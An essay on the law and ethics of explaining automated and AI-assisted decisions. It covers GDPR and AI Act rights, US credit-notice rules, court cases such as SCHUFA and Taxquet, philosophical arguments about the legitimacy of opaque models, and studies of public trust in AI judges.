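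Uber disputes this. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says it never automated permanent removals and that the fine is disproportionate because it removed only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud and the other years from 2018 to 2022 that the case covers. Uber has appealed, according to Rijo (2026) in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, so the fine is not final.

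When software from Workday, an American company, screens out a job applicant, Workday and the employer can each blame the other. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used the software and was rejected every time. Workday argues that it only evaluates qualifications and that employers make the decisions. In June 2026 a federal judge allowed Mobley to pursue claims that the software had screened out applicants unlawfully, for example by using gaps in their work history as a proxy for disability. Montgomery notes that the same judge had already accepted that a seller can share liability if employers hand part of their hiring to its tools. Mobley still has to prove that the software discriminated against him.

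### What the law requires

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has two main rules on this subject. Article 22 restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, lists the exceptions: a contract may make the decision necessary, a law may authorise it, or the person may explicitly consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand that a human being intervene, give her own view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". (Britain has moved away from this model. Since February 2026 it has allowed most such decisions, provided that the organisation offers safeguards.)

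An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve every result. European regulators say that a token review doesn't count, and an article in the National Law Review advises companies to check that reviewers have enough information and authority to depart from the recommendation. A ban on token reviews is difficult to enforce because a reviewer who agrees with the system 99% of the time may be careless, or the system may usually be right.

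Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have made the GDPR harder to evade. In the SCHUFA case (2023), a German bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a low score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA said it had only supplied a score and the bank had made the decision. If the court had accepted this, neither company would have had to explain the score, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, so the credit agency has to answer for it too.

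In the second case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (2025), a phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough. The court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or a court, which will weigh the agency's interest in secrecy against the woman's interest in an explanation. Rijo reports that an Austrian court later gave the agency four weeks to comply.

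That arrangement resembles Cofone and Strandburg's proposal, since a company can no longer decide for itself that its secret matters more than the applicant's question. But a counterfactual does little to show that a decision was wrong, so a company could meet this duty without giving her what she needs to win.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further in one respect, because it also applies when a person makes the final decision. It covers decisions with serious effects that rely on certain high-risk systems, including those for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. The person affected can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Amendments in 2026 postponed the requirements for these systems to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Article 86 is in a separate chapter that was due to apply from August 2026, so its start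 date is debatable. But because the right depends on the rules for high-risk systems, applicants can't safely count on it before December 2027.

American law on credit is older and more specific. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant its principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons must be specific, so a lender may not simply reply that she failed to reach the required score or didn't meet its internal standards. The rule makes no exception for complicated models, and the official commentary requires the lender to give the actual reason even if the applicant won't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

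The rule also applies to a loan officer who decides on a hunch. He must name the facts that counted against the applicant, even if he can't explain how he weighed them. He may not know which facts those were, and a lender with an opaque model may need a method such as Shapley values to choose them. The required notice is also brief. According to the commentary, it can list "length of residence" without saying that the applicant's was too short, and more than four reasons are unlikely to help her.

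Even a brief notice can help an applicant whose records are wrong. If the lender used a credit report, a separate law requires it to name the agency that supplied the report, and the applicant can then get a free copy. The woman with someone else's debt in her file could learn from the notice that debt had counted against her, find the false entry in the report, and require the agency to investigate it.

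## Whether a decision nobody can explain can be legitimate

A bank that uses an opaque model to refuse a loan can meet its legal duties by sending the applicant a few reasons. She may still ask what gives the bank the right to decide in a way that nobody can explain. A court that uses such a model has to take this question more seriously, because a defendant cannot go to another court as a loan applicant can go to another bank.

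### The parity argument

The best-known defence of opaque models is that rejecting them for being opaque applies a double standard. This follows if people are right to accept decisions that doctors and judges cannot fully explain, and if a model can be at least as transparent as those doctors and judges.

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) supported the first premise with evidence that people know their own reasons poorly. Zerilli and colleagues argued that some proposals for regulating AI set a standard that no human decision-maker could meet. They took their standard from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who observed that people explain one another's actions by citing beliefs and aims. For example, we can explain that a woman opened her umbrella because she thought it was raining, without describing her nerve cells. Zerilli and colleagues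 concluded that a model's decisions need roughly this kind of explanation, and that an account of its internal workings is unnecessary.

Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, thinks it is better to compare opaque models with specialists than with ordinary people. We expect most people who make important decisions to explain them in terms that others can follow, but we don't expect this of specialists. A family leaves the house when an alarm detects carbon monoxide, even if none of them knows why the gas is deadly. Ross suggests that people ask for transparency mainly as a sign that a process deserves trust, so they could accept an opaque model if they had other good grounds for trusting it. She adds that banning opaque models has a drawback, because they could be most useful in fields such as medicine and farming, where much is at stake.

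Her comparison is weaker than it looks in one respect. The family doesn't understand carbon monoxide, but a toxicologist does, and other toxicologists can check what he says. Some models have no such expert. The nurses in the newborn unit are a closer match, because at first they couldn't explain their hunches even to colleagues. But a blood test could soon show whether a hunch was right, and no such test exists for a forecast about one defendant.

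Even if both premises are true, an institution can restore consistency by raising its standard for people rather than lowering it for models, or it can keep its present standard for both. An article on Verfassungsblog, a site for debate on constitutional law, argues for keeping the present standard in public administration. An agency that uses AI would write the same letter of reasons as before, in ordinary language, and would remain fully responsible for the decision. This standard treats people and software alike, but it isn't lenient, because an official who can find no lawful ground for the model's result would have no reasons to give in the letter.

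### Where people and models differ

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) argue in *Algorithmic and human decision making* for a double standard, under which algorithms should in some situations be more transparent than people have to be.

Federal investigators of the Uber crash in Tempe found that the car's sensors had detected the woman it hit more than five seconds before the impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. Each time it changed the label, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. Engineers had to look at how the software worked to find this fault, because an explanation in terms of beliefs and aims, such as "the car didn't realise she was there", would have hidden it.

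Shared experience lets people anticipate many human errors. When a driver says that the sun was in his eyes, listeners who know what it is like to be dazzled can infer that he would also have missed a cyclist but would have been safe on a cloudy day. They can't make such inferences about software that discards a pedestrian's path when it relabels her. But shared experience doesn't reveal every influence on a decision. The shoppers in the stocking experiment didn't know what had influenced them, and neither would anyone who imagined being in their place.

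Algorithms also differ from human experts in scale. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that an arbitrary decision may do little wrong when one employer or bank makes it, but is serious when the same algorithm shuts a person out everywhere. Suppose five banks each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, a good applicant has a one in 100,000 chance of being refused by all five. If all five use the same model, her chance is one in ten. The average error rate is the same in both cases, so comparing accuracy would not reveal the difference.

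Uniform errors are also easier to correct, since one repair covers all five banks, but only if somebody is looking for the fault.

A judge can also respond to unforeseen facts, such as a lawyer's explanation that the defendant missed court because he was in hospital. An institution can keep this ability by letting an official override the model. But the mid-Atlantic bail judges, who had that power, raised misconduct on average by using it, so giving defendants a chance to be heard may harm other people.

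These differences undermine the second premise, because a model can be as transparent as a judge, in the sense of Zerilli and colleagues, and still leave people less able to foresee its errors, escape them or argue with it. They do not show that opacity always disqualifies a model. A hospital might use one opaque model to order bed linen without worrying about any of them.

### Whether better results give a right to decide

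If a model makes better decisions than people do, perhaps that alone gives it authority. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offered a theory like this in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). On his view, someone normally has authority over a person if she would act better on the reasons she already has by following his directives than by deciding for herself. For example, a hiker who wants to get off a mountain alive does better to obey her guide. She has to let his instructions replace her own weighing of the route, because if she followed him only when she agreed, she would make the same mistakes as she would alone.

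Suppose a patient would choose the right dose of a drug 50% of the time by herself, 70% with her doctor's advice and 80% with a model's. The model seems to pass Raz's test without anyone having to explain how it works.

Raz's theory also requires directives to reflect the reasons that apply to the person. A model that selects the treatment with the longest expected survival may therefore have no authority for a patient who would rather live a shorter time without being confined to bed. Raz also accepted that some choices are more important to make for oneself than to get right. A model that predicted which of two suitors would make a woman happier would still not be entitled to choose her husband. In a 2006 essay, he added that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate, since otherwise they could follow the right one only by luck. A vendor that keeps its test results secret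 would fail this condition, but it could meet the condition by publishing them, even without explaining any individual output.

The theory fits bail less well than medicine. The judge follows the model, and she may well predict better by deferring to it. The defendant is held by force and isn't following anyone's advice. A defender of the theory could reply that he too has reason to support a system that protects people from crime, and that an accurate model serves this reason. But if the model is wrong about him, he loses his liberty without making anyone safer. Raz's test therefore supports giving the model authority as the judge's adviser much more strongly than it supports giving it authority over the defendant.

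The philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing more than other people does not give someone the right to rule them. In *Democratic Authority* (2008) he imagines telling an expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A neighbour who knows more about nutrition has no right to dictate what a family eats. On this view, a court's right to detain people comes from the law and from the citizens who can change it. Better predictions may be an excellent reason for a court to use a model, but they do not give the court that right.

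### Reasons that citizens can assess

Matthew Crawford holds that authority in a liberal society depends on articulated reasons. In *Algorithmic Governance and Political Legitimacy*, published in American Affairs, he points to the written opinion in which a judge grounds her decision in law, precedent and common sense. He argues that the opinion turns the decision from "mere fiat" into something a free people can assent to. He admits that people deceive themselves about their reasons, but thinks democratic politics can't do without the practice of giving them. Liberalism began from the belief that power corrupts, but if even a model's builders cannot follow its logic, citizens can only trust whoever runs it.

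One reply is that citizens can assent earlier. They might read the results of a trial of the model, debate them, and vote to let courts use it even though nobody can explain its individual outputs. They would then have reasons for the policy, though the defendant would have none for his own score. Crawford would probably answer that a vote every few years is little protection against power that is exercised daily.

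Lazar develops the link between reasons and democratic authorisation further by comparing authorisation to consent. A patient's consent to an operation means little if she doesn't know what the surgeon will do, and she needs to be able to withdraw it. Similarly, citizens can't properly authorise power they have no means of examining. Lazar imagines a town that appoints 1,000 litter constables by a secret computer draw, informs only the people chosen, and keeps no record. The next day nobody can tell a real constable from an impostor. He concludes that the town has failed to give any of the constables authority.

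He requires that a reasonably competent citizen be able to determine whether officials are using their power within its limits. For this, citizens need information about the whole system, such as which rule it applies, what data its builders used, who authorised it, and whether a slightly different but equally good model would have treated people differently. They don't need to understand the model's mathematics or receive a separate explanation for every decision.

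Lazar uses the Australian scheme Robodebt to show how much such information can reveal. The welfare agency took people's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights to check the benefits they had received in each one. A woman who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. The agency could then demand repayment of benefits she had properly claimed while out of work. In 2020 the government agreed to refund about 470,000 debts. Once people knew how the agency averaged incomes, they could see that it had no right to apply that rule.

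Lazar also answers the parity argument. He argues that an official can describe the procedure she followed, the evidence she used and her authority to decide, without knowing her private motives. He also denies that tested medicines prove explanations unnecessary. Patients accept a drug with an unknown mechanism because trials have tested it, their doctors want them to recover, and they have other grounds for trusting those doctors. A defendant often has none of these assurances, because nobody has tested most bail tools this way and the prosecutor doesn't share the defendant's interests.

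One of Lazar's arguments is less persuasive. He thinks someone who makes every decision by horoscope and happens to do well is less self-determining than someone who understands why the same decisions were right. He thinks the same of a community that relies on models even scientists can't understand. But the person following horoscopes succeeds by luck. Someone who takes aspirin without knowing how it works still has a good reason to take it, and a community that adopts a model after a careful trial is more like the person taking aspirin than the one following horoscopes.

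Lazar thinks officials owe explanations mainly to the political community, so on his view they can sometimes explain a decision privately to the community's representatives. A bank regulator could study a secret credit model on everyone's behalf, but a woman the bank refused a loan would still know nothing about her own case. Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) starts from the position of people like this woman, and argues that they need explanations to represent their own interests inside institutions that have power over them and that they can't easily leave. They need to know the rules in advance so that they can plan, and after a decision they need to know how the institution applied those rules so that they can object. Vredenburgh argues for explanations of the rules and the reasons behind them, which an institution can often give without tracing every calculation.

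Her argument is strongest for benefits, jobs and loans, where a person can plan and object. It gives less reason to explain a fraud check in detail, because dishonest applicants also use the information to plan.

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher holds that legitimate public decisions require procedures that people can take part in and understand. He argues that both become harder as governments rely more on complex algorithms. He doubts that human reviewers would solve this, since they may not understand the system any better than other people, and he thinks that refusing to use algorithms would mean giving up real benefits. His conclusion may be too pessimistic, because people can help set a system's purpose even when they can't take part in its calculations. Few citizens understand the models that central banks use to set interest rates, but a legislature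 can still change a bank's goals or replace its governors.

### Who gains power from an explanation

The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk objects that explanations can make people more dependent. In *Beyond Transparency*, she points out that a counterfactual explanation tells someone how to get a different result but gives them no way to judge whether the requirement makes sense.

She imagines a child-protection algorithm that lists what parents must change to keep their child, such as keeping appointments, stopping drinking or moving house. They would have little choice but to obey, even if they couldn't see how moving would make the child safer. The explanation gives them some power, because they can use it to keep their child, but it also lets the state direct their private lives. Social workers can make intrusive demands too, but parents can argue with them.

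Publishing technical details about the model creates a different dependence, on experts who can interpret them. Most citizens can't, and according to Pamuk, many officials can't either. These experts often work for the companies that build such tools. They can choose what to emphasise and what to leave out, and voters can't remove them.

Pamuk argues that governments should justify the system as a whole to the public. Officials would have to say what they want it to achieve, why they chose their measure of success, and who gains or loses from it. They can defend these choices even if nobody can follow how the model weighs its inputs.

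Her examples include the algorithm that set A-level grades in Britain in 2020, when exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. In England, the exams regulator adjusted teachers' predictions so that each school's results would resemble its results in earlier years, and lowered almost 40% of the grades. A counterfactual explanation for one student might have been that she would have got an A if earlier students at her school had done better. This would have been true but useless to her. But the public could understand that the system was meant to prevent grade inflation, and could see that gifted students at weak schools were getting lower grades as a result. After protests, the government dropped the algorithm within days.

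A public debate about grade inflation would not have helped a student whose records the regulator had mixed up with someone else's, though.

In *Why I Am Not a Technocrat* (2019), the economist Glen Weyl criticised leaving policy to experts who use formal methods to optimise outcomes. He argued that such methods always leave out things that matter, which outsiders may know about. He concluded that designers should make their systems simple enough for outsiders to understand and criticise. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Contra Weyl on Technocracy* (2021) that Weyl had combined several different things under one name, and that formal rules can restrain powerful people as well as serve them.

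A fixed formula for drawing electoral districts supports Alexander's argument, since it leaves politicians less room to draw districts in their own favour. But anyone can rerun such a formula to check whether officials followed it. An opaque model restricts the official who uses it more than whoever built it, so Weyl's criticism applies more strongly to opaque models than to formal rules in general.

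### Verdicts, lotteries and secret ballots

Democracies already accept some decisions that come without reasons. Juries are the hardest case for the view that legitimacy always requires reasons, because a jury can send someone to prison for life without explaining its verdict.

In 2004 a Belgian jury convicted Richard Taxquet of taking part in the murder of the politician André Cools. The jurors answered 32 questions about eight defendants, and only four concerned Taxquet. They gave no reasons, so he complained to the European Court of Human Rights. In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the court held that juries don't have to give reasons, but that the accused and the public must be able to understand the verdict. A judge's instructions on the law and the evidence, or precise questions to the jury, can make this possible. The four questions were too general to show Taxquet which evidence had convinced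 the jurors, so the court found his trial unfair.

Jurors have authority without giving reasons because they are ordinary citizens with no career to advance by convicting someone. They also hear both sides, usually in public, and many of them have to agree. Their silence protects them from pressure and leaves them free to acquit a defendant the government wants to convict. In England and the United States, a jury's acquittal is normally final, while a convicted person can appeal.

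A risk model shares almost none of these features. It doesn't deliberate or need protection from angry relatives, and it gives no reasons because it is complex. But a court could apply the lesson of *Taxquet* by telling a defendant what the model predicts, which facts it used and what threshold the court applied. He would still know less than a defendant whose jury had answered precise questions, because a question such as "Did he plan the killing?" separates one finding from the others, while a risk score combines everything into one number.

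A lottery chooses one person over another for no reason. It can be fair when people have equal claims and there isn't enough for everyone, as with places at a popular school, because it gives each of them the same chance and excludes bribery and prejudice. But the draw has to be sound. In 1969 the United States drew capsules containing birthdays to decide the order in which it would draft young men for the Vietnam War. The organisers had not mixed the capsules properly, and men born late in the year tended to be placed early in the order. Statisticians could detect this because the dates and the results were public.

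This justification doesn't extend to a model that sorts people by risk, because such a model is useful only if their claims differ. A court that released defendants by lot would ignore the differences it is supposed to consider. A lottery could help where models can't reliably distinguish between people. If only 30 of 100 equally good credit models would approve an applicant, a bank that picked one of them at random for each application would give her a 30% chance each time. A bank that always used the same model might refuse her for years because of its arbitrary choice of model.

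Voters don't have to give reasons for their decisions. Secret ballots protect them from bribes and threats, and each voter has the same small share of power, which belongs to her by right. John Stuart Mill argued in 1861 that people should normally vote in public, because a vote is also power over others. Modern democracies rejected this for citizens, but most still expect elected representatives to vote openly, because they exercise power on behalf of others. A court or company that uses a model to decide about people is in the same position as a representative.

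In all three cases, people can examine the procedure even though one step comes without a reason. They can attend the trial, watch the draw and recount the votes. They can't examine a secret model this way, but they can partly do so with an opaque model that outsiders can test.

### What people accept

Surveys and experiments can measure whether people accept a decision, but not whether it is legitimate. Courts depend partly on voluntary compliance, so they have reason to care about both.

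*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, cites a 2018 Pew survey in which 56% of Americans found risk scores for parole unacceptable and 42% acceptable. In a 2024 American study by Kim and Peng, people generally preferred human judges to AI, but members of racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than members of the majority group did. One possible explanation is that people who expect bias from human judges see less risk in replacing them.

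In two experiments reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that people considered proceedings before an AI judge less fair than those before a human judge. A hearing and a more interpretable decision narrowed the gap. People seemed to favour human judges more because they believed them to be accurate and thorough than because they doubted an AI would let people speak. If so, the preference may have little to do with a wish for human contact, and evidence about accuracy might change many people's minds.

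People may also think they understand human decisions better than they do. In *The Human Black-Box* (2022), Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues asked people how well they understood a decision-maker, then had them try to explain how it worked, which usually makes people realise how little they know. Participants' confidence fell more when the decision-maker was human than when it was an algorithm, which suggests that they had overestimated their understanding of humans more. Bonezzi and colleagues think that people imagine how they would decide themselves and assume that others do the same. They conclude that holding more accurate algorithms to higher standards of transparency than less accurate people may harm society. The British Psychological Society's summary of the work rightly stresses the words "more accurate", because someone first has to prove in each field that the algorithm is more accurate.

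When people have to choose between accuracy and interpretability, many choose accuracy. Anne-Marie Nussberger and colleagues ran seven studies with 2,475 participants, published in 2022. Participants valued interpretability, especially when the stakes were high or resources were scarce. But if they had to give up accuracy to get it, they preferred accuracy, especially in those same situations. These findings count against the assumption that the public supports a right to reasons however much accuracy is lost. They don't refute the right itself, since a majority could also vote to save money on defence lawyers without showing that defendants have no right to them.

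People's attitudes to algorithms change with experience. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less likely to rely on it than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it do better than a human forecaster. They seemed to forgive human errors more readily. But in 2019 Jennifer Logg and colleagues found that people gave the same advice more weight if they believed it came from an algorithm. The two results are compatible, because Logg's participants had mostly not seen the algorithm fail. Experienced professionals in her studies relied on algorithmic advice less than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result. A tool's popularity may therefore depend on whether people have noticed its mistakes, so a court shouldn't assume that people who welcome a tool at first will continue to consent to its use.

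Explanations can make people considerably more willing to accept a decision. UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* reports a 2026 study in which 859 British adults imagined losing a court case that a judge had decided with help from AI. Some learned how the AI worked, some learned how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. On a seven-point scale, confidence in the reliability of the process averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Intention to appeal averaged 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among those who learned how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation. Feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust.

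The title overstates the result. If the scale ran from 1 to 7, confidence with an explanation was only slightly above the midpoint of 4, and emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60 but remained below the midpoint. Even with an explanation, people were more inclined to appeal than not, and someone who had really lost a case might be harder to reassure. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), another study of public opinion, quotes a respondent who would never rely on AI in a legal dispute, and an explanation might not change that person's mind.

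A false explanation could have raised trust just as much, because participants could not check what they read. Even an empty reason can sometimes persuade people. In a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, someone asked to go ahead of people who were about to use a photocopier. When he had five pages to copy, 60% agreed if he gave no reason, 94% if he said he was in a rush, and 93% if he said only that he had to make copies, which told them nothing. When he had 20 pages, the empty reason worked no better than none, so people seem to pay more attention when a request is more inconvenient.

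Higher trust also doesn't mean that people trust a system in the right cases. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) tested different explanations of a predictive-policing tool. Participants who received both text and images reported trust of about 61, compared with about 41 for the others. But the type of explanation made no major difference to how often they trusted the tool appropriately.

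Fewer appeals could therefore be a good or a bad sign for a court. If an explanation shows people with weak cases why they lost, it saves them the time and money of appealing. But if it reassures everyone equally, it also discourages appeals from people whose cases the court got wrong. To tell which is happening, the court would have to compare how often people with strong and weak cases appeal, because average trust can rise either way.
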